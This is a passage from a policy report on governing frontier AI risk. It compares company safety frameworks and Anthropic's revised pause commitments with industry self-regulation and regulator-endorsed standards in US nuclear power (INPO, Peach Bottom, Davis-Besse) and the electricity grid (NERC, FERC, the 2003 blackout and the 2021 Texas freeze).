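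Under the standards, an organization defines risk and explains how it will measure consequences and likelihood before it sets its criteria. The company frameworks mostly go straight to a list of dangerous abilities. They rely heavily on model tests without explaining how a test score translates into the probability or severity of real-world harm. It is also unclear whether the same label means the same level of risk in different areas, so a "High" cyber model may be more or less dangerous than a "High" biology model.

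A stricter rule might resemble the one in the medical-device standard, which lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if it systematically assesses how differences between the two devices could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic both compare new models with existing ones to decide how much testing to do, but neither makes clear whether it assesses the differences in this way.

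Several developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The approach is reasonable in principle, and European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But AI developers choose different baselines, and some compare themselves with their competitors. If five developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, each can report a small marginal risk while total risk keeps rising. To limit total risk, a regulator would need to fix the baseline or use an absolute limit.

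The standards rarely provide for third-party stress tests of a model or for an early warning sign that triggers deeper testing, both of which appear in some frameworks. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC can take as long as twelve. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend combining the standards' discipline with the frameworks' specific tests and safeguards. They worked from published documents, so some of the missing explanations may exist inside the companies.

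SaferAI researchers carried out the 65-criteria study and contributed to both the Oxford comparison and *Open Problems*. The broad agreement among the three works is therefore weaker evidence than if they had come from unconnected groups.

### Missing knowledge, disagreement and neglect

*Open Problems* lists 39 unresolved questions and sorts 38 of them by cause. Eight stem from a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 18 from a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, and 12 from a failure to apply practices that already have support.

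The first category combines missing knowledge with disagreement, which call for different responses. Much of it is missing knowledge. For example, researchers can try to remove dangerous information from a trained model, but determined attackers can often recover it, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Evaluators also don't know how to design tests that stay valid as models improve. More research could solve these problems, but a legislature could not solve them by requiring results that no developer can yet achieve.

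There is some disagreement about how much access outside assessors should have. Assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but deeper access could expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Experiments can show how much each kind of access reveals, but someone still has to weigh scrutiny against secrecy. Researchers also disagree about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some want developers to justify every important release with a safety case. Others worry that a method designed for mature technology would create false confidence in a model whose dangers are poorly understood.

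The 18 problems of fit arise where an established method assumes something that is not true of frontier AI. The standards normally start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Engineers in older industries use past accidents to predict failures, but frontier AI has a short history and its most serious risks may have no precedent.

The 12 failures of application are the most useful to a legislator looking for something to require now. Developers often choose and pay their own outside assessors, and may be able to veto the publication of bad results. Financial auditing has similar, well-known conflicts of interest, and proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish. Companies also reveal little about how they decide to use new models internally, even though they often use their most advanced models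 internally first. Incident reporting is largely voluntary outside the EU, so the public record overrepresents cases that attracted attention.

Fourteen of the problems concern the two stages at which an organization sets and then applies its criteria for acceptable risk, and Ziosi and colleagues attribute none of them to a lack of scientific consensus. The list is illustrative, and a short list in one area may only mean that few people have studied it. Still, it gives little support to the idea that legislators should wait for better science before deciding how much risk the public should bear.

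### Guidance written by the industry

Developers also write guidance together through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and introduced a series of technical reports on the subject in April 2025. The reports cover topics such as how to set capability thresholds and choose a baseline for marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues class these reports, along with the UK AI Security Institute's work, as specific technical guidance that its publishers can easily update.

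The forum's members know which tests and safeguards are practical, and they can revise their reports much faster than ISO can revise a standard. They also have an obvious interest in what the reports conclude. Stelling and colleagues note that the forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. That may well be true, but the argument also serves companies that want to keep their thresholds flexible. A group of developers would probably not meet OMB's definition of a consensus standards body, but a regulator could still use the reports as evidence of what is feasible and set the limits itself.

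### Whether a promise to pause lasts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of whether companies keep voluntary commitments when doing so becomes difficult. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. By version 2.2, the commitment already had an exception that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous ability without equivalent ones, though it would then also press the US government to act.

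Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaces the unilateral commitment to pause with industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing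 ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Critics replied that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

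Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but its argument does not show that a voluntary commitment is adequate. The public would need a promise to pause precisely when competition is strong, yet Anthropic cited strong competition as a reason to drop its promise. The argument supports a rule that binds every developer at once much better. A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks would not be enough, because it could penalize a developer for ignoring a promise to pause but probably not for openly deleting the promise first.

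Other companies also weakened their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and removed a commitment to external testing of its safeguards. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils responsible for safety decisions and changed a threshold from roughly doubling the pace of AI research to "substantially accelerating" it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, whereas Anthropic explained its decision at length. Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the company publishes marked-up copies showing the changes (Anthropic, 2026).

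Anthropic voluntarily slowed the training and release of new models in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps the company had already taken. One was to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

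A developer can therefore pause without a standing promise to do so, even after arguing that pausing alone could be harmful. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt in the original policy, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

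## Nuclear power: industry guidance endorsed by the regulator

Anthropic cited competition as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. In response to an accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities created an organization to inspect one another's plants. It was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close plants. The NRC also accepts some industry-written guidance as a way to comply with its rules.

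### Three Mile Island and shared reputation

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had made much the same mistake without serious consequences, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

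Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation and profits. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, as INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* recounts. William Lee, a utility executive who led the effort, later said the companies had realized "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to a newsletter from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (NEI 1999). The utilities had also learned that complying with regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe.

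Lee's remark implies that every company has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, because one company's accident can lead the government to tighten the rules for everyone and the public to oppose new plants. This shared reputation encouraged the industry to police itself, but it also gave companies a reason to keep each other's failings from the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

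### Inspections, ratings and premiums

INPO writes performance objectives, guidelines and good-practice documents, and evaluates plants and corporate offices against them. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. After a visit, the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn at a closed annual meeting how the plants compare, and few want to explain a poor rating to their peers.

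Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit problems and for INPO to criticize managers bluntly. NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

Insurance adds a financial incentive to the peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the companies it insures also own it and bear one another's losses. According to Trout, a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance, and the other insured companies have a direct interest in seeing the plant improve.

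Sharing costs was not enough by itself. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, already covered the utilities' liability to the public before 1979. In 1975, Congress had also amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, so that all operators would contribute after a major accident at any plant. Trout points out that the operators still created no mutual insurer or effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island, when they began to pay premiums in advance. Operators seem to have found a possible charge after a disaster easier to ignore than a yearly premium. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has a commercial interest in the case for insurance, but this part of the history is evidence against insurance as much as for it.

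### Peach Bottom: peer pressure and a shutdown order

The best-documented test of INPO's influence took place at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long letter on the plant's history. Austin (1988), one of the company's top executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. A year later, Pate wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it a rating of 5. INPO sent a small team to check on progress in April 1986, and Pate met privately with both executives. Since 1984, NEIL had required access to INPO's reports as a condition of insurance. The NRC also criticized the plant's management in June 1986. In October, INPO found some improvement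 and raised the rating to 4.

The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers that operators were behaving badly and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On March 24, 1987, the agency learned that operators had been sleeping on duty, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later, it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that on at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at the same time.

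INPO had identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but the company could accept a bad rating and keep selling electricity. INPO also had no legal right to evidence. When Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation in December 1987, the chief operating officer resisted strongly before giving in. The NRC could compel the company to act, but it too had known about the poor management for at least nine months before doing so.

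Once the plant had closed, INPO's opinion mattered much more. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that any improvements were unlikely to last. In his January letter he went further, blaming the corporate nuclear organization and complaining that the company had punished plant staff but apparently nobody at headquarters. INPO also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to senior NRC officials. Trout, citing a history of INPO by Joseph Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the firing of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. This seems to refer to Philadelphia Electric, though in his letter Pate formally asked the company itself to hand over the information.

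The NRC agreed that the trouble extended beyond the control room. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) cited the failure of both plant and corporate management to identify and correct the problem. The agency proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest up to that time, and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown was a much heavier penalty, costing the company about $250 million, including plant modifications and replacement electricity, by the time the NRC approved a restart in April 1989.

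### A short rule and a long guideline

INPO's guidelines have no legal force of their own. For plant maintenance, the NRC connected industry guidance to the law more formally by accepting it as a means of compliance. The NRC concluded that it needed a rule because proper maintenance is essential to safety, according to its *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1995).

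The agency issued the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, in July 1991, and it took effect five years later. The rule is performance-based, so it prescribes few methods. A plant must monitor important equipment against goals it sets itself, in proportion to the equipment's importance for safety, and must correct any shortfall. It doesn't have to set goals for equipment if it demonstrates that preventive maintenance is already keeping that equipment in good order. NRC's *Requirement for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the rule covers safety equipment and some other equipment, such as items whose failure could trigger an emergency shutdown.

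The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, says in *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* that the rule neither required new maintenance methods nor changed how often plants had to do preventive work. A plant owner reading the rule would therefore know what to achieve but have little idea how to convince an inspector that the plant had achieved it.

The industry's body for regulatory matters, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, supplied the missing detail in a 1993 guideline, NUMARC 93-01 (NUMARC). The council soon merged into the Nuclear Energy Institute, which has published later editions (NEI). Under the guideline, a plant lists the equipment the rule covers, ranks it by its importance to safety, and sets criteria for how reliable and available it should be.

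An emergency diesel generator must start when a plant loses outside power. A plant might decide, for example, that more than two failures to start in two years are too many. While the generator meets that criterion, the plant can treat its ordinary preventive maintenance as effective. After a third failure, it has to look for the cause, fix the problem, and set a goal to show whether the repair has worked. The plant uses its judgment in setting the criterion, and one that allowed ten failures would rarely require it to act, so the NRC's inspectors need to be able to challenge the criterion.

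The NRC then reviewed the guideline. It can endorse industry guidance in a regulatory guide, and NRC's *Regulations and Guidance* notes that it may take exceptions when it does so. The regulatory guide for maintenance is Regulatory Guide 1.160. Its 2018 revision, *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, endorses edition 4F of the industry guideline "with clarifications" and describes methods that NRC staff find acceptable. The industry writes the guideline but cannot widen its own legal protection by revising it, because each new edition needs another endorsement.

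In June 1995, a year before the maintenance rule took effect, the agency also published lessons from early implementation at nine plants, according to NRC's *Reports and guidance documents; availability, etc*. The notice describes the rule as the agency's first regulation that was both performance-based and "risk-informed", meaning that it accounts for how much each piece of equipment contributes to the risk of an accident.

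A plant operator does not have to use the guideline. It can propose another method and show that this meets the rule, and the NRC cannot punish it merely for departing from the guideline. Most operators have little reason to try, since an alternative requires extra work and the regulator might not accept it. The EU's code of practice for AI works in a similar way.

If the NRC had incorporated the guideline by reference instead, a plant with a better method would have needed an exemption or a new rule. Endorsement avoids this and lets the NRC accept a new edition without amending the regulation, but the NRC must still amend the regulation to make a recommendation compulsory. The original rule said only that plants "should" consider the overall effect on safety when they took equipment out of service for maintenance. In Callan (1998), NRC staff asked to require a safety assessment beforehand,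 and the Commission amended the rule the next year. The industry then revised its guideline to explain how to do the assessment, so the NRC again relied on the industry for the method.

### What the safety record can show

No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because meltdowns are rare. About a hundred reactors over 47 years gives very roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If meltdowns happened on average once every 5,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in that time.

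More frequent events provide better evidence. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Fewer emergency shutdowns probably mean better-run plants. They also save money, as recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million by INPO's estimate. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports clear evidence that operating plants' performance has improved since 2000.

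Separating INPO's contribution from everything else that changed is much harder. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes the improvement over the previous 20 years to factors including the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator, INPO, and the NRC's greater attention to risk. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group of similar American plants outside it. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager call industry consortia "key to improving safety outcomes" in nuclear power and aviation. That may be right, but the nuclear record is equally consistent with INPO having helped a great deal or only modestly.

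### Davis-Besse

By 2002, INPO had been inspecting plants for more than two decades and the maintenance rule had been in force for almost six years. That March, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure alone, kept the cooling water in. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

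For years, boric acid had built up on the lid and rust particles had repeatedly clogged the filters of air monitors inside the containment building. The company kept operating the plant without finding the cause, and neither INPO, during its visits, nor the NRC's inspectors made it investigate properly.

The NRC came close to doing so. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, it asked operators of vulnerable plants for information about inspecting their own nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refueling in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's Inspector General later concluded that the staff had made this decision largely to limit the cost to the company.

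Davis-Besse is a serious counterexample to the claim that peer inspection plus a powerful regulator will catch a dangerous problem, because both had the chance and missed it. Peer reviewers depend heavily on what a company notices and is willing to tell them, as INPO had already found at Peach Bottom, and a regulator's power to close a plant is of little use if it hesitates over the cost. In the system's favor, workers found the cavity before the lining failed because the NRC had insisted on an inspection and repairs, but the lining might have failed if the plant had run for a few more months.

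The case also suggests that performance-based rules can miss a hazard until something fails. A plant can count how often a generator fails to start and compare the count with a criterion. But a corroding lid works normally until it breaks, so the plant has to monitor its physical condition. Under a rule that judged AI developers only by results, a dangerous model would likewise go unaddressed until it caused harm.

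INPO later published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which defines safety culture as the values and behaviors that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". The principles apply to everyone from the board of directors down. The emphasis on the board is sensible after Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse, although values are harder to audit than maintenance records.

### The conditions for peer policing, and frontier AI

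Three conditions helped the nuclear arrangement work. There were few enough companies for their chief executives to meet in one room, the companies shared much of the cost of an accident, and a strong regulator could act when peer pressure failed. Two of these conditions are now under some strain. Camacho reported that in April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early to commit or did not say whether they would join. However, TerraPower, which is outside the pilot, joined INPO itself that July, according to ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

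The NRC has cut inspectors' hours on routine checks by 38%, and Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans to reduce inspections by citing the industry's robust safety culture. If that culture depends partly on fear of the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it. The agency also proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, though the main changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not mention the maintenance rule.

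Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare. But membership is voluntary, and the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight. It publishes guidance, as INPO does, but doesn't send engineers from rival companies to a member's offices to grade its safety work. Trout calls it a possible "germ" of an AI equivalent to INPO, with a very long way to go.

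Competition is an important difference between the two industries. In 1979, American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and their test results and security arrangements can be commercially sensitive. They may also worry about antitrust law if they agree among themselves to delay a model. Inspectors employed by an independent body could reduce the confidentiality problem, but a legislature might have to solve the antitrust problem.

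The condition of shared costs is only partly met. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation and could cause a long industry slump. This is plausible for a disaster that frightened the public about AI in general. After a smaller accident, though, customers might switch to a competitor, which would benefit from its rival's carelessness. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson system for sharing the cost of an accident.

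Trout proposes to create that shared interest by law, with an insurance mandate that would encourage the leading developers to form a mutual insurer covering catastrophic risks. As policyholders, they could vote for its board, giving them some say over one another's conduct. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns, however, of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident", whereas the nuclear industry insures a much narrower set of accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Above that cap, operators' incentive to police one another has to come from reputation or regulation.

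The largest difference from nuclear power is that no American agency licenses frontier models or has experience inspecting them comparable to the NRC's with nuclear plants. A nuclear plant needs a license to operate, and the maintenance rule applies to every license holder (NRC). Endorsing the Berkeley profile or the Frontier Model Forum's reports would therefore accomplish little unless a law first imposed a duty that developers could meet by following the guidance. The law would also have to define that duty by a result an inspector could check. At a nuclear plant, for example, a diesel generator has to start when the power fails. For a general-purpose model, a legislature would have to specify which harms the developer must prevent and how reliably.

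## The electricity grid: voluntary standards made mandatory

The NRC endorses the nuclear industry's maintenance guideline but lets plants use other methods. Congress chose a stricter arrangement for the electricity grid. An industry-based body writes reliability standards, and once a federal agency approves them, every company that owns, operates or uses the high-voltage network must comply. Congress also set the powers and limits of each body, so the grid's record is evidence of how this division of labor works in practice.

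### Voluntary rules on a shared network

Power companies in the eastern United States and Canada share one connected grid, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbors. After a large blackout in 1965, the industry founded a council in 1968 to write common rules. The council later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). First and Faugust (2025) write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that compliance in those years relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

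The central rule, the "N-1 criterion", required operators to run the network so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to prepare the network to survive the next one. Keeping this safety margin costs an operator money, and much of the benefit goes to other companies.

That became a problem in the 1990s, as the industry became more competitive. A NERC panel and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC then worked with the industry on a draft law, which its board approved in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed. The industry asked for binding rules for much the same reason Anthropic gave in 2026 for not pausing alone.

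### The blackout of August 14, 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, some for four days, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), computer failures began at 2:14 p.m. at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and its operators had no backup for the alarms they lost. At 3:05, the network in northern Ohio could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. The operators did not understand what was happening, so they neither cut demand nor properly warned their neighbors, and the failure spread beyond Ohio shortly after 4 p.m.

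The investigators listed seven violations of NERC's rules. FirstEnergy committed four, including failing to return the network to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line. Regional coordinators, which oversee the grid across company boundaries, committed the other three. One of these violations was using out-of-date data to monitor the network in real time.

Penalties alone would not have solved the problem, because some of the rules were too weak. NERC had no specific requirements for trimming trees, and some of its planning rules were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. The Task Force blamed the companies that drafted and voted on the rules for these weaknesses at least as much as it blamed NERC, which was not structurally independent of them. It concluded that standards that were both clear and mandatory "might have averted the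 start of this blackout".

### Who does what under section 215

Congress acted in August 2005. The Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's draft almost word for word. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, creates the following procedure:

1. FERC certifies a single organization to write and enforce standards. It chose NERC in 2006. NERC is still not a government agency.
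2. NERC drafts a standard through an open process with public comment and a balance of interests, and files it with FERC.
3. FERC may approve the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition.
4. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC.
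5. FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or revised standard on a specific matter.
6. Once a standard is in force, NERC can fine a company for violating it, subject to FERC's review. FERC can also impose penalties itself.

FERC can thus choose the subject of a standard and set a deadline, but it cannot write the text. In 2010, NERC and several trade associations accused FERC of dictating the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to respond to an order but could meet it in any equally effective way.

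Congress made the most basic decision itself by defining "reliable operation", which requires operators to keep equipment within its limits so that a sudden disturbance does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation of the network or cascading failures. Congress also barred NERC and FERC from ordering anyone to build new power plants or lines. Engineers decide how to meet the goal within the limits Congress set.

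### Order 693

NERC submitted 107 standards, many of them based on its earlier voluntary rules. In March 2007, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, known as Order 693, made 83 of them mandatory, though FERC ordered NERC to revise 56 of those. FERC rejected none of the 107 outright, but held back the remaining 24 until NERC supplied more information.

One commenter objected that section 215 did not allow FERC to approve a standard and demand changes to it at the same time. FERC answered that these were two separate actions and that the statute allowed each. This approach was practical because an imperfect rule could protect the grid while NERC improved it, and FERC has relied on it heavily since. By March 2016, FERC had issued 819 instructions about standards, whereas First and Faugust count only three new or revised standards that it had sent back by 2025.

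The maximum penalty began at $1 million per violation per day and rose with inflation to $1,584,648 by 2025. Most penalties are far smaller. In 2009, NERC filed 564 older and relatively minor violations in one batch, of which 541 carried no fine and the other 23 carried fines totaling $91,000. By contrast, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The range is reasonable because the statute requires a penalty to reflect the seriousness of the violation and the company's efforts to fix it.

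Some evidence suggests that the mandatory standards have worked. Transmission owners now have to control the trees near their lines, and First and Faugust report that no contact with trees has led to a cascading outage since the law changed. The worst such contact, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. But large cascades were rare before 2005 too, and First and Faugust acknowledge that the improvement may be "sheer luck". In the Florida blackout of 2008 and the Southwest blackout of 2011, as in the 2003 blackout, operators did not know enough about the state of their network.

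### Ten years of advice about winter

NERC relied on advice about winter preparation for a decade before it had a mandatory standard, which allows a natural test of the difference between advice and mandates. In February 2011, an Arctic front disabled power plants across Texas and the Southwest. FERC and NERC investigated and made recommendations, and NERC issued guidelines and held training seminars.

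NERC also began work on a mandatory standard, but dropped it after a committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority" in 2013. The committee thought the effects of the 2011 freeze were isolated and that the guidelines dealt with it adequately. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps".

| Cold-weather emergency | NERC's response |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Guidelines and training; work on a standard begun and then dropped |
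| January 2014 | More voluntary measures |
| January 2018 | A new project to write mandatory standards |
| February 2021 | First mandatory standards submitted four months later |

The February 2021 storm was much worse. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states that broke down, lost output or failed to start. Unplanned outages were more than four times as large as in 2011. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

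According to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, so most of these units failed in weather they were supposed to handle. The inquiry estimated that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have reduced outages by 67% in the main Texas grid and by about half in two neighboring regions.

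FERC later wrote that the industry had known it needed to prepare since at least 2011. It cited a finding that in 2019 a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed "still had no winterization provisions". FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" (Daily Energy Insider's *FERC and NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages* (2021)). This slightly overstates the failure, because the survey implies that two-thirds of the companies had made some provision, but on a shared grid the unprepared third can cause a blackout for everyone.

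A mandatory standard for power plants would not have prevented all the failures. Fuel problems caused 31% of them, mostly because natural gas production and processing broke down. NERC's authority covers only the bulk-power system, so it cannot order gas well owners to protect their wells from freezing.

The disaster also did not fit the statute's definition of reliable operation well. The Texas grid operator deliberately cut off customers and so prevented the cascading failure that Congress had wanted to avoid, but many people died in the resulting blackouts.

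### Making winter preparation mandatory

FERC approved the first cold-weather standards in August 2021. They required plant owners to have a plan that included freeze protection, annual inspections and training. The second set, approved in FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), required owners to draw up a corrective plan if their equipment could not withstand specified cold conditions.

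NERC's draft would have been not much stronger than advice, because owners could declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons and had no deadline for completing corrections. FERC approved it but ordered NERC to write objective criteria for exemptions, name someone to review them and add a deadline. It also told NERC to shorten the five-year period for existing plants to install freeze protection. Some companies argued that FERC had no power to require new equipment at existing plants. FERC replied that Congress had ruled out only orders to expand or build capacity.

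FERC (2024) approved an improved version and asked for further changes. The version now in force, EOP-012-3, took effect on October 1, 2025 (FERC 2025).

The failure of voluntary advice is well documented, but it is too early to know how well the mandatory standard works, because it has been through only one full winter in its current form. A good test would compare how often plants fail at temperatures they were designed to withstand, before and after the rules. The storms compared should be of similar severity, because a winter without blackouts might just have been mild.

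### Slow drafting, industry votes and paperwork

The current version of the winter standards came more than 14 years after the 2011 freeze and more than four and a half years after the 2021 storm. NERC estimated in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years, it had dealt with only about 15% of the instructions in Order 693.

One cause of delay is that the companies vote on the rules that will bind them. A draft normally needs a two-thirds majority. In 2010, FERC complained that the voters could delay a standard indefinitely, even one that FERC itself had ordered, and told NERC to change its procedures. Since 2011, NERC's board has had two ways to respond. It can hold a technical conference and then a new vote that needs only 60%, or it can have a compliant draft written without waiting for the voters to agree.

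NERC's board first used these powers in 2024. Wind, solar and battery plants sometimes disconnect during a minor disturbance when they should keep running, and FERC had set a deadline for a standard on the problem. Companies voted the draft down several times because they disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment. After a technical conference, NERC revised the draft, and it passed. The board used the powers again in January 2025, for the winter standard.

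The votes have a purpose, because engineers who run the plants may know that a proposed rule is impossible for older equipment, and FERC might not. But the replies to this objection all involve overruling the voters or threatening to. The system seems to work best when FERC sets a deadline and NERC's board is willing to enforce it.

NERC is also trying to speed up its ordinary procedures. *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* (Henry, 2025) cites the trouble with the renewable-energy and winter standards as a reason for reform. NERC's board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*), so it is too soon to judge the results.

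The complaint about paperwork was largely right, at least in the early years. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and NERC and its regional partners had to prepare a full file on each one, even the trivial ones. The backlog took staff away from more urgent cases. Missing records are also easier to prove than poor engineering, so an enforcer can punish bad record-keeping more reliably than dangerous conduct. The Berkeley group's preference for documentation that an auditor can check carries the same risk.

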